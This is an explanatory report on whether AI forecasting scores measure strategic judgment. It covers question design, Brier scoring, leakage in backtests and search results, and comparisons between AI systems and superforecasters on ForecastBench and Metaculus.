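# Forecasting accuracy as a test of strategic judgment in AI

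## Forecasting questions, scores and the parts of strategic judgment

Forecasting means stating in advance how probable an event is. Meteorologists have scored their forecasts since the middle of the twentieth century. Systematic scoring of forecasts about politics and world affairs came later and owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected experts' predictions for years, compared them with what happened, and then ran tournaments in which volunteers competed for accuracy. In the 2020s, researchers began asking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the same kind of question.

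Most tests of AI systems have answers that are already written down. Those answers may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score shows only memory. Questions about future events, such as next year's election, have no answers yet, so several organisations have proposed forecasting accuracy as a clean test of judgment about the real world. Some also treat it as a guide to how well a system would plan and make decisions. How good a guide it is depends on which questions are used and how the forecasts are scored.

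### Three questions, and the making of a fourth

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a closing date and written rules for deciding the answer. It resolves when the answer is officially settled, once the outcome is known. The rules take up most of the text. For example, in November 2025 Good Judgment Open's *Will the Fidesz party list win the most seats* (2025) invited the public to forecast Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, in which Viktor Orbán's Fidesz faced a new opposition party, Tisza. Under the rules, a tie in seats went to the party with more votes, disputes waited for certified results after all appeals, and a vote postponed beyond 30 September had a separate answer option. At one point before the election, forecasters as a group gave Fidesz about a 55% chance of coming first, but it did not. Polymarket, a betting site, asked whether Tisza would win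 the most seats, and PolyCoach's *Will TISZA*, a page of trading data, records that this question resolved Yes on 12 April 2026.

A ceasefire is harder to define in a forecasting question than a seat count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in which quarter of 2025, if any, a bilateral ceasefire in Ukraine would take effect. Pauses limited to humanitarian corridors and agreements not yet in force did not count. The crowd's final forecast gave 98% to "Not before 2026", which was correct. Good Judgment Open ran a similar question and had to clarify its rules twice. In March 2025 it specified that the ceasefire had to cover the whole of Ukraine, and in August it specified that a peace deal ending all hostilities would also count.

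The answers to market questions are less open to dispute. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the closing value of the S&P 500 Index* (2025) opened in August 2025 and named a Federal Reserve database as the source of the answer. The correct answer was the range from 6,750 up to 7,000.

People wrote these questions by hand. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to write questions, in enough detail to follow one from start to finish. Bosse, Mühlbacher and their colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. One of the system's questions was whether OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its blacklist under two named executive orders between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

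The process began in late September with 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles. An agent with web access read each seed and proposed a few rough questions. A second agent made each question precise by defining its terms, setting start and end dates in a stated time zone, and naming a source that would exist at the end of the year. Other agents then rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could determine the answer. After the ratings and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 candidates remained. In late October, agents gathered evidence on these questions, and the models being tested used it to estimate probabilities. In mid-January 2026, three agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth resolved any disagreements.

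The three agents got the Venezuela question wrong. OFAC keeps its list in a database that such agents struggle to search, and Bosse and colleagues point out that finding no search results does not mean that nothing happened. A human expert who checked 100 of the resolutions found four errors, two of them on questions that the system should have annulled. The answer key for a test of this kind therefore contains errors too, at a rate that Bosse and colleagues put at about 5%.

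### Before the event or after it

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. The question is a fair test of forecasting only if the model's cutoff falls before the end of that year, because a model with a later cutoff could answer from memory. Developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls them "more of a guideline than a guarantee". An inaccurate cutoff is one source of leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers.

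In a prospective test, forecasters record their probabilities before the outcome occurs. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench this way. Every second Sunday it releases 1,000 questions, AI developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts, and a program updates the scores each night as outcomes arrive. The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs prospective tournaments. It reports that 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, competed in its spring 2026 round on 297 scored questions, including whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus's own bots receive the question, its background, the resolution rules and their fine print, a summary of recent news and the date. They must write out how each outcome could come about before they give a probability.

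In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already resolved, without access to information from after the forecast date. FutureSearch calls this "pastcasting". Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's current set as 1,907 resolved questions, which agents research in a frozen snapshot of the internet. Backtesting is attractive because it is fast. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said his company could evaluate a new model within a day of its release, while everyone who relied on live questions had to wait weeks or months.

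One study can mix the two designs. Google released Gemini 3 Pro late in 2025, after Bosse and colleagues had finished their research for the autumn questions. They gave the model the October evidence, set the date in its instructions to October, and scored it alongside the other models.

### Scoring a probability

The commonest measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single question it is

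(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

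Raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it does not. The change therefore improves the score on average only when the event's real chance is above 0.8.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. A Brier score of 0.15 may be excellent on close elections and poor on questions whose answers were nearly certain, so scoring forecasters relative to others on the same questions helps allow for difficulty. Metaculus ranks bots by relative scores called peer scores. According to Metaculus, these are essentially differences between forecasters' log scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability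 each forecaster gave to what happened.

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about seven in ten of the events called 70% likely happen. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. About 29% of the questions in the FutureSearch set resolved Yes, so a program that answered 29% every time would be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual questions. Its Brier score would be about 0.21.

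To separate the two things, Bosse and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bands of probability and break the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the share of questions that resolve Yes, so it is the same for every forecaster (about 0.207 in this set). OpenAI's GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.018 and a refinement of 0.076, which gives a Brier score of 0.149. The smaller GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated, at 0.015, but its refinement was lower, at 0.067, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.155.

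Researchers often compare AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a top record in forecasting tournaments, originally those of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, recruited 39 of them for ForecastBench. Each first forecast 20 questions alone. About halfway through the nine-day exercise, they could read and discuss one another's reasoning. The benchmark uses the median of their forecasts. Metaculus has its own panel, called Pro Forecasters. Ten of them took part in the spring 2026 tournament, on 99 of the questions.

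### What strategy involves besides prediction

Strategic judgment is the ability to reach goals when outcomes depend on others. Suppose a government wants a neighbouring state to withdraw its troops from a disputed border region and must decide whether to impose sanctions.

Part of the task is to anticipate whether the neighbour's trading partners will go along with the sanctions and whether the neighbour will retaliate. The FutureSearch set contains real questions of this sort about Iran after the United Nations reimposed sanctions in 2025: whether Russia or China would declare that they would not implement them, and whether Iran would give notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government, however, needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some action or event occurs. Here, that means the chance of a withdrawal if it imposes sanctions and the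 chance if it does not.

The next part of strategic judgment is choice. Suppose advisers put those two chances at 40% and 25%. The government still has to weigh a gain of 15 percentage points against the trade it would lose, and to compare sanctions with options that nobody has requested forecasts for, such as a narrower embargo or a private offer.

The neighbour is also making plans. If it expects sanctions on its banks, it can move its reserves beyond their reach. Once the sanctions are in force, it can route its trade through third countries. A government that repeats what worked last time may find the other side ready for it. Strategic judgment therefore also includes adaptation to opponents, which means noticing how they have adjusted and changing course in response.

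The remaining part of strategic judgment is influencing what others do. A public threat might lead the neighbour to withdraw its troops before any sanction takes effect, or it might make withdrawal humiliating and so less likely. Diplomats might persuade allies to join the sanctions, so that keeping the troops in place would hurt the neighbour more. Such moves change the probabilities that the government's forecasters are trying to estimate.

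### The case for accuracy as a measure

The argument from forecasting scores to strategic judgment has four premises:

1. No system can have memorised an event that has not happened yet.
2. Scores on such events reflect skill.
3. That skill is the anticipation part of strategy.
4. Anticipation largely determines good strategic choice, or at least reliably indicates it.

If all four hold, a system with excellent scores on elections, wars and markets has shown much of what the government in the sanctions case would want from an adviser, on questions whose answers nobody could have leaked.

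Metaculus makes many of these arguments for FutureEval, the benchmark that includes its bot tournaments. In the February 2026 launch statement, Metaculus (2026) argues that the benchmark resists contamination and gives a real-world measure of reasoning because the answers do not exist yet. It adds that developers cannot train on the test directly, and that the ability being tested is relevant to decisions. On the benchmark's own page, Metaculus goes further, calling the test "guaranteed leak-proof" and describing prediction as key to planning and decision-making. It also says that forecasting involves, among other things, understanding human motivations.

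Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch go further, calling forecasting "a robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". In the interview with The Transcript Desk, Schwarz gave as a reason that testers can ask forecasting questions of any difficulty and get the answers by waiting, whereas experts who write other kinds of test are running out of problems that they can solve and the models cannot. He also gave versions of the later premises, saying that a lot of geopolitical forecasting consists of working out all the players' real incentives, and that every decision involves an implicit forecast of what will follow from each option. Neither organisation states the fourth premise outright. Schwarz also limited his claim, saying that coding, AI research and dealing with people are kinds of intelligence that also matter enormously, and that most people would struggle to use an oracle if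 they had one.

Both organisations have a stake in the argument. Metaculus runs the benchmark, awards $175,000 a year in prizes through it and writes forecasting questions for clients. FutureSearch sells forecasts, which Schwarz said cost a dollar or two each. It also reports on its website that its system outperforms the strongest single-model agent in its comparison, on a benchmark it built itself.

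Parts of the argument also have support from people who don't sell forecasts. The research group Epoch AI accepts the first premise for ForecastBench because the outcomes are unknown when the models answer. *Evaluating Forecasting is More Difficult than Other LLM Evaluations*, an academic position paper, grants that forecasting could show whether language models have effective models of the world, but questions how far anyone can yet trust the published scores.

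## What future events protect against, and what can still leak

The first premise addresses a well-known weakness of AI tests, that the answers may be in a model's training data. Researchers used a set of models called Hubble to measure how much this raises scores. They trained one model on text that contained test material a known number of times, and a twin on the same text without it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalyses the results and reports that a single copy of the material raised accuracy by about one percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 by about 40.

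Commercial models show the same effect. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, records when each problem first appeared. Relative to newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did 9 to 10 percentage points better on problems from just before their training cutoffs than on problems from just after.

Questions about future events are protected from contamination only until the events happen. Models trained after that can learn the answers from news reports, even if the questions themselves never appear in the training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 Federal Reserve statement for signs of inflation but may simply recall that inflation rose. Searching the training data for the text of the test, a common check for contamination, would not reveal this.

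*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parametric leakage, where the training data include the outcomes, from feature leakage, where later information reaches the model through its inputs. The wording or selection of the questions can also reveal answers.

### Training data that run past the cutoff

Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to help testers build backtests without leaks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city, 15 November in San Francisco. They add that the model might have guessed,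 since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

Some stated cutoffs cover only the main phase of training. Text that developers collect later, such as users' ratings of answers, and updates to the finished product can both introduce more recent news. In 2025, the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration that January, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. If a developer leaves a model unchanged after release, the release date is a firm limit on what it knows, but a tester who relies on that date can't use questions that resolved before it.

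Some testers have tried to keep those questions by telling the model to ignore what it has learned since a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 had resolved before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff and 276 after the latest. They instructed each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have scored about equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to strategy.

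Asking the models to reason in writing first made little further difference. Models trained specifically for reasoning kept a larger gap in Brier score than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though almost none of their written reasoning referred to anything after the date. A tester who reads the reasoning for signs of cheating would therefore accept forecasts that still benefit from leaked knowledge.

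The 52% probably doesn't measure leakage alone. The later questions may have been harder, and models legitimately have more background on periods their training data cover well. Li and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead. This comparison is good evidence that the instruction fails, but it doesn't show exactly how much leakage remains.

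Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data could not contain the outcomes. When they split these questions by date, four of the five models did better on the earlier half because the models' background knowledge was going stale. Auditors usually take this pattern for leakage.

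Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leakage by deliberately adding it to a model's training data. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5, on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one copy. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. For comparison, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini differed by 0.006 in the FutureSearch test described earlier.

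Even a faint memory helps because the Brier score squares the error. Suppose a model's honest forecast earns a score of b, and leaked knowledge moves that forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, so the score falls to (1 − w)²b, and the improvement is

b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

If the forecast without leakage is 0.4 and the event happens, b is 0.36. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that complete knowledge would have given. The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising outcomes, where good judgment would be most impressive.

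Detecting leakage in a commercial model requires leakage-free forecasts for comparison. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with archived ForecastBench forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after, which suggests leakage, although only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. A comparison with models from other developers showed no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

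None of this affects a prospective test, because an outcome that has not happened when the model answers cannot be in its training data, even if the stated cutoff is inaccurate. A recently updated model will have more recent background information than an older one, but that advantage is legitimate, just as it is for a human forecaster who reads the morning's news.

### Search results from after the date

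Most AI forecasting systems search the web, so in a backtest the tester must also hide pages written after the forecast date. Search engines' date filters do this badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to those dated between January and September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize.

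*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of nearly 400 resolved questions on each of two search engines. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after the search's cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and at least one page revealed the answer outright for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A forecasting model given leak-free pages from the Google searches had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. When given pages that leaked strongly, it scored 0.10. The causes of leakage included pages that publishers had later updated, boxes of related stories, and wrong dates in the pages' metadata.

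The order of search results can also leak information, even if every page is genuinely old, because a present-day search engine ranks pages partly by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

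Filtering the results reduces the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor found later facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the auditor had cleared. But filters can also introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that an updated article may originally have reported something misleading. Removing it spares the model a false lead that a forecaster at the time would have faced. A frozen copy of the web, like the one FutureSearch uses, keeps out later edits, but the software that ranks its pages can still reflect later knowledge.

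In a prospective test, a search engine cannot return pages that reveal the outcome, because the event has not happened yet. It can still return betting odds and other people's forecasts, which a system might copy. The outcome itself can leak only when a question stays officially open after the event that decides it, for instance while an election authority certifies a result. A system that finds the news in that interval is reporting the outcome rather than predicting it, so its score is weak evidence of forecasting ability.

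### Questions chosen with hindsight

Paleka and colleagues describe another kind of leakage, which they call logical leakage. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humanity will discover alien life before 2040. If the question has already been resolved, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. Similarly, a dataset of questions that had all resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Any model that realised it was taking a backtest could infer that the answer was yes. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another.

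Questions that researchers write from old news have a related flaw, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of asking this in October, so the question's existence suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset without giving it any news, and it answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

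Testers can avoid logical leakage by including a question only if they could have confirmed its answer by now, whichever answer turned out to be true. A question written from news must also be one that someone at the time would plausibly have wanted answered, which is harder to check.

Writing questions in advance removes both problems from a prospective test if the organisers wait for all the answers. If they publish scores early, a milder version returns. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve Yes next month but usually cannot resolve No until the deadline. Early scores are therefore based on too many questions that resolved Yes, which favours forecasters who lean towards Yes.

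### Tuning to a template

Prospective tests have no such protection against developers who learn the format. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from databases, and Paleka and colleagues list the templates that generate them. In one count, about half the questions came from a database of armed conflict. In one template, the question is whether a country will have more events of some type, such as battles, in the next 30 days than its 30-day average over the past year. In another, the question is whether the number will be more than ten times as high as one plus that average.

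A developer could download the database, work out how often each comparison had come out Yes in the past, and build those rates into a forecasting program, using past rounds as practice questions in the same form. The program could then score well even if its only information about each war were a row of numbers. Paleka and colleagues do not document anyone doing this, and they stress that developers can exploit a benchmark's quirks unintentionally while trying to improve. Using past rates this way is not leakage, because the developer learns nothing about any particular outcome, and historical frequencies are a proper part of forecasting. But a high score on such questions is weak evidence of the understanding of people and governments that the later premises require.

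Metaculus says nobody can train on its test directly. This is true of the answers, but developers can still tune a model to the question format. Metaculus's questions are more varied, which makes this tuning harder.

### The AIA Forecaster

The most careful claim that an AI system has matched superforecasters comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) and rests on a backtest. (Stadie is also one of the two researchers who planted leakage in Qwen3.5.) The system comes from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, ten AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and a formula then moves the combined probability towards 0 or 1 to correct for excessive caution.

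On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the AI system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110. The difference was not statistically significant, so the report calls the two indistinguishable. But the superforecasters had answered before the events, while the AI system answered afterwards, with date restrictions on its searches.

Those restrictions sometimes failed. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff date of 21 July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025 because the search tool had read a live price display on a web page. To estimate how often this happened, Alur and colleagues had a language model check 4,411 search results for leaks, and it flagged 236. After checking 502 results by hand, they estimated that about 47 of the flags were correct and that the model had missed about 26 other leaks, for a total of about 73 leaks, or 1.65%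 of the search results.

The share of questions affected could be much higher, because each question draws on many results. If a question used ten results and each leaked independently, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15%. Alur and colleagues describe a more extreme case from their own tests on a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored better than any other model they tried in the system, but they dismissed the result as "a mirage" after finding that 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

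A version of the main system without the last corrections had a Brier score of 0.1159. Removing every response flagged for a leak changed the score to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. The detected leaks evidently had little effect on the score. However, the detector had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the manual sample, and the system's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034. Leaks that completely gave away the answers to about 3% of questions of average difficulty would be enough to produce a lead of that size.

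The model's memory is a smaller worry. The report gives the training cutoff for o3, the OpenAI model behind the system, as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. Both dates precede the questions, but the later one is less than two months before them, and Paleka and colleagues advise a margin of a few months.

Alur and colleagues also ran the system on live prediction markets between 15 and 21 August 2025, which ruled out leaked outcomes. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. The live test supports the claim that the system can compete with market prices over a few days. No superforecasters answered these questions, so the comparison with them still depends on the backtest.

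### What the protection costs

The most obvious drawback of a prospective test is the wait. A developer who changes how a system searches cannot learn whether the change helped until enough questions resolve, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one under test. Clean backtests are also getting harder to build. They need questions that resolved after the model's cutoff but before today, and Paleka and colleagues show that this window is shrinking as developers train on more recent data and release models more often. If developers began updating models continuously, the window could disappear.

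Researchers who want results quickly also tend to use questions that resolve soon. All 64 live markets in the AIA test closed within eleven days of its start. ForecastBench includes questions with dates as late as 2050, but nobody can score those for decades. Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short range may not carry over to longer range, which is a serious limitation for a measure of strategic judgment. In the sanctions example, the government needs to know whether its neighbour will still have troops in the border region in two years, and an AI's record of good forecasts about next week is limited evidence that it can predict that.

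Nobody can repeat a prospective test, either. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting method on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. Because the models were run at different times, two versions of GPT-5.4 answered 831 questions and Gemini 3 Flash answered 709 from a different pool. The pools differed in difficulty. On questions from the betting site Polymarket, market prices had a Brier score of 0.149 in the first pool and 0.162 in the second. Differences between the models' raw scores would therefore partly reflect differences between the questions. Scoring each model relative to the market helps, but a model released in 2027 can only be backtested on the 2026 questions, which makes every kind of leakage possible again.

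A forecasting test is contamination-resistant if the organisers fix the questions in advance, record every forecast before the event that decides the answer, and do not let the outcomes affect which questions count. Under those conditions, no system can have found the outcome in its training data or search results. These conditions do not rule out copied forecasts, lucky guesses or programs tuned to a template.

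## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Two public tests regularly compare AI systems with top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. Metaculus gives bots and its Pro Forecasters the same questions in the same weeks. Neither test's latest results show a statistically significant gap between the best AI entries and the best people. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence, because ForecastBench compares answers to questions asked two years apart.

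### How ForecastBench compares people and models

ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources. Four are sites where people make forecasts: Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and two prediction markets, Manifold and Polymarket. These supply "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other five are databases covering armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. A program writes "dataset questions" by filling in templates with their data. Karger and colleagues designed each round to draw equal numbers of questions from every source, although the conflict database, ACLED, is by far the largest.

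Forecasters give one probability for each market question and eight for each dataset question, one for each of eight dates from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions can stay open for years, so under the original rules the program scores a forecast on an unresolved question against the previous day's crowd forecast on the source site, which rewards agreement with the crowd. Once the question resolves, the program uses the real outcome instead.

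In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared models with human forecasters on 200 questions drawn from the models' question set. Superforecasters clearly beat the best model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast in a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience.

The superforecasters have not answered the questions that today's systems face, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that good forecasts on easy questions earn less credit and poor forecasts on hard questions are penalized less. Suppose the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster scored 0.16, and a new system later scored 0.08 on easier questions where a typical forecaster scored 0.12. The system has the better (lower) raw score,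 but the superforecasters beat the typical forecaster by more (0.06 against 0.04), so a simple adjustment would rank them higher. This works only if the typical forecaster is equally skilled both times. AI entrants have improved a great deal since 2024, so the adjustment must estimate how hard each set of questions would have been for the same forecaster.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported the results on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

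Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103, where lower is better. On an index that gives 50% for always answering 50% and 100% for perfect foresight, the superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. The best AI score on the index had risen by 2.4 points over a year. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would catch up in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

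The Forecasting Research Institute also claimed that the index was a proper scoring rule. A reader doubted this because, on a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which encourages forecasters to answer 0% or 100%. The institute accepted the correction and said it did not affect the rankings.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

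The evidence comes from one-sided tests of whether each system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test with too little data can miss a real difference, and the last three values are quite compatible with one. The institute says that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

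AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no system with a named developer had done before. The institute gives the market result more weight because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up large amounts of data helps on dataset questions.

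In mid-April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the index. That 4.5-point gap closed in about three months, whereas the best overall AI score had taken a year to rise by 2.4 points. Cassi had improved how its system gathers and organises information, but some of the change may reflect which questions happened to resolve.

### The dispute over the human baseline

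Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament project, rejects the parity claim. It has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells its superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies. But some of its objections are sound, and the institute accepts the most important one.

The human baseline is static. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while AI developers have kept improving their systems and answering new ones. The institute acknowledged in its July announcement that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results.

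Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise understated how well people can forecast. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and they did not work in teams, although research on superforecasting has found that teams do better. The company says an average of about eight people forecast each question, whereas even a basic client order gets at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July claim, says the superforecasters in the exercise worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", which is broadly fair despite the discussion period halfway through.

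The comparison favours people in one respect. As one reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results compared a single model with the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The questions are also in dispute. All of them are yes-or-no, but Good Judgment says most of its clients need probabilities across several outcomes or a range of values. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also says many market questions are effectively dataset questions. Its examples include the record for the warmest July and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a forecaster can approach with climate records and sports statistics. It also suspects that some systems copy market prices.

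Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench supplies the questions, so it cannot test whether a system would know what to ask. Better scoring would not fix this. In the company's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or missed the politics that made a topic matter. The government in the sanctions example would need help deciding what to ask before it needed any probabilities.

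### Bots against ten professionals

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the frozen baseline. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten Pro Forecasters and a team of bots answered the same 99 questions, some of them numerical or multiple-choice. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

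Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the tournament's other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two results. For a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

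| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

If the Pros gave 70% to an event that happened, a score of −20.03 means the bot gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means about 69%. Even a score of −4.87, the lower end of the spring interval, means about 67%. The spring data therefore make a large Pro lead on this kind of question unlikely.

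The Pros still had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and better on numerical ones (3.47). Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, because there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones. Bots can also gain points on some numerical questions without any foresight. If the answer must be a whole number but the question accepts decimals, a program can put all its probability on whole numbers, which is laborious for a person to do on the website. Metaculus changes the format when it notices such a question.

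Individual people did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, though only four did in the summer. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) reports the −0.26 score and finds no significant change in the bot team's standing since spring (p = 0.784).

In its reply to the July claim, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had led AI models in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That was a fair description of Q2 2025, when Metaculus estimated the probability of such a large Pro lead arising by chance at 0.00001. It did not fit the spring results, which Metaculus published later, in September 2026.

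The comparison may slightly favour the bots, because a Pro who answered on the first day and did not update the forecast had older news than a bot that answered just before the question closed.

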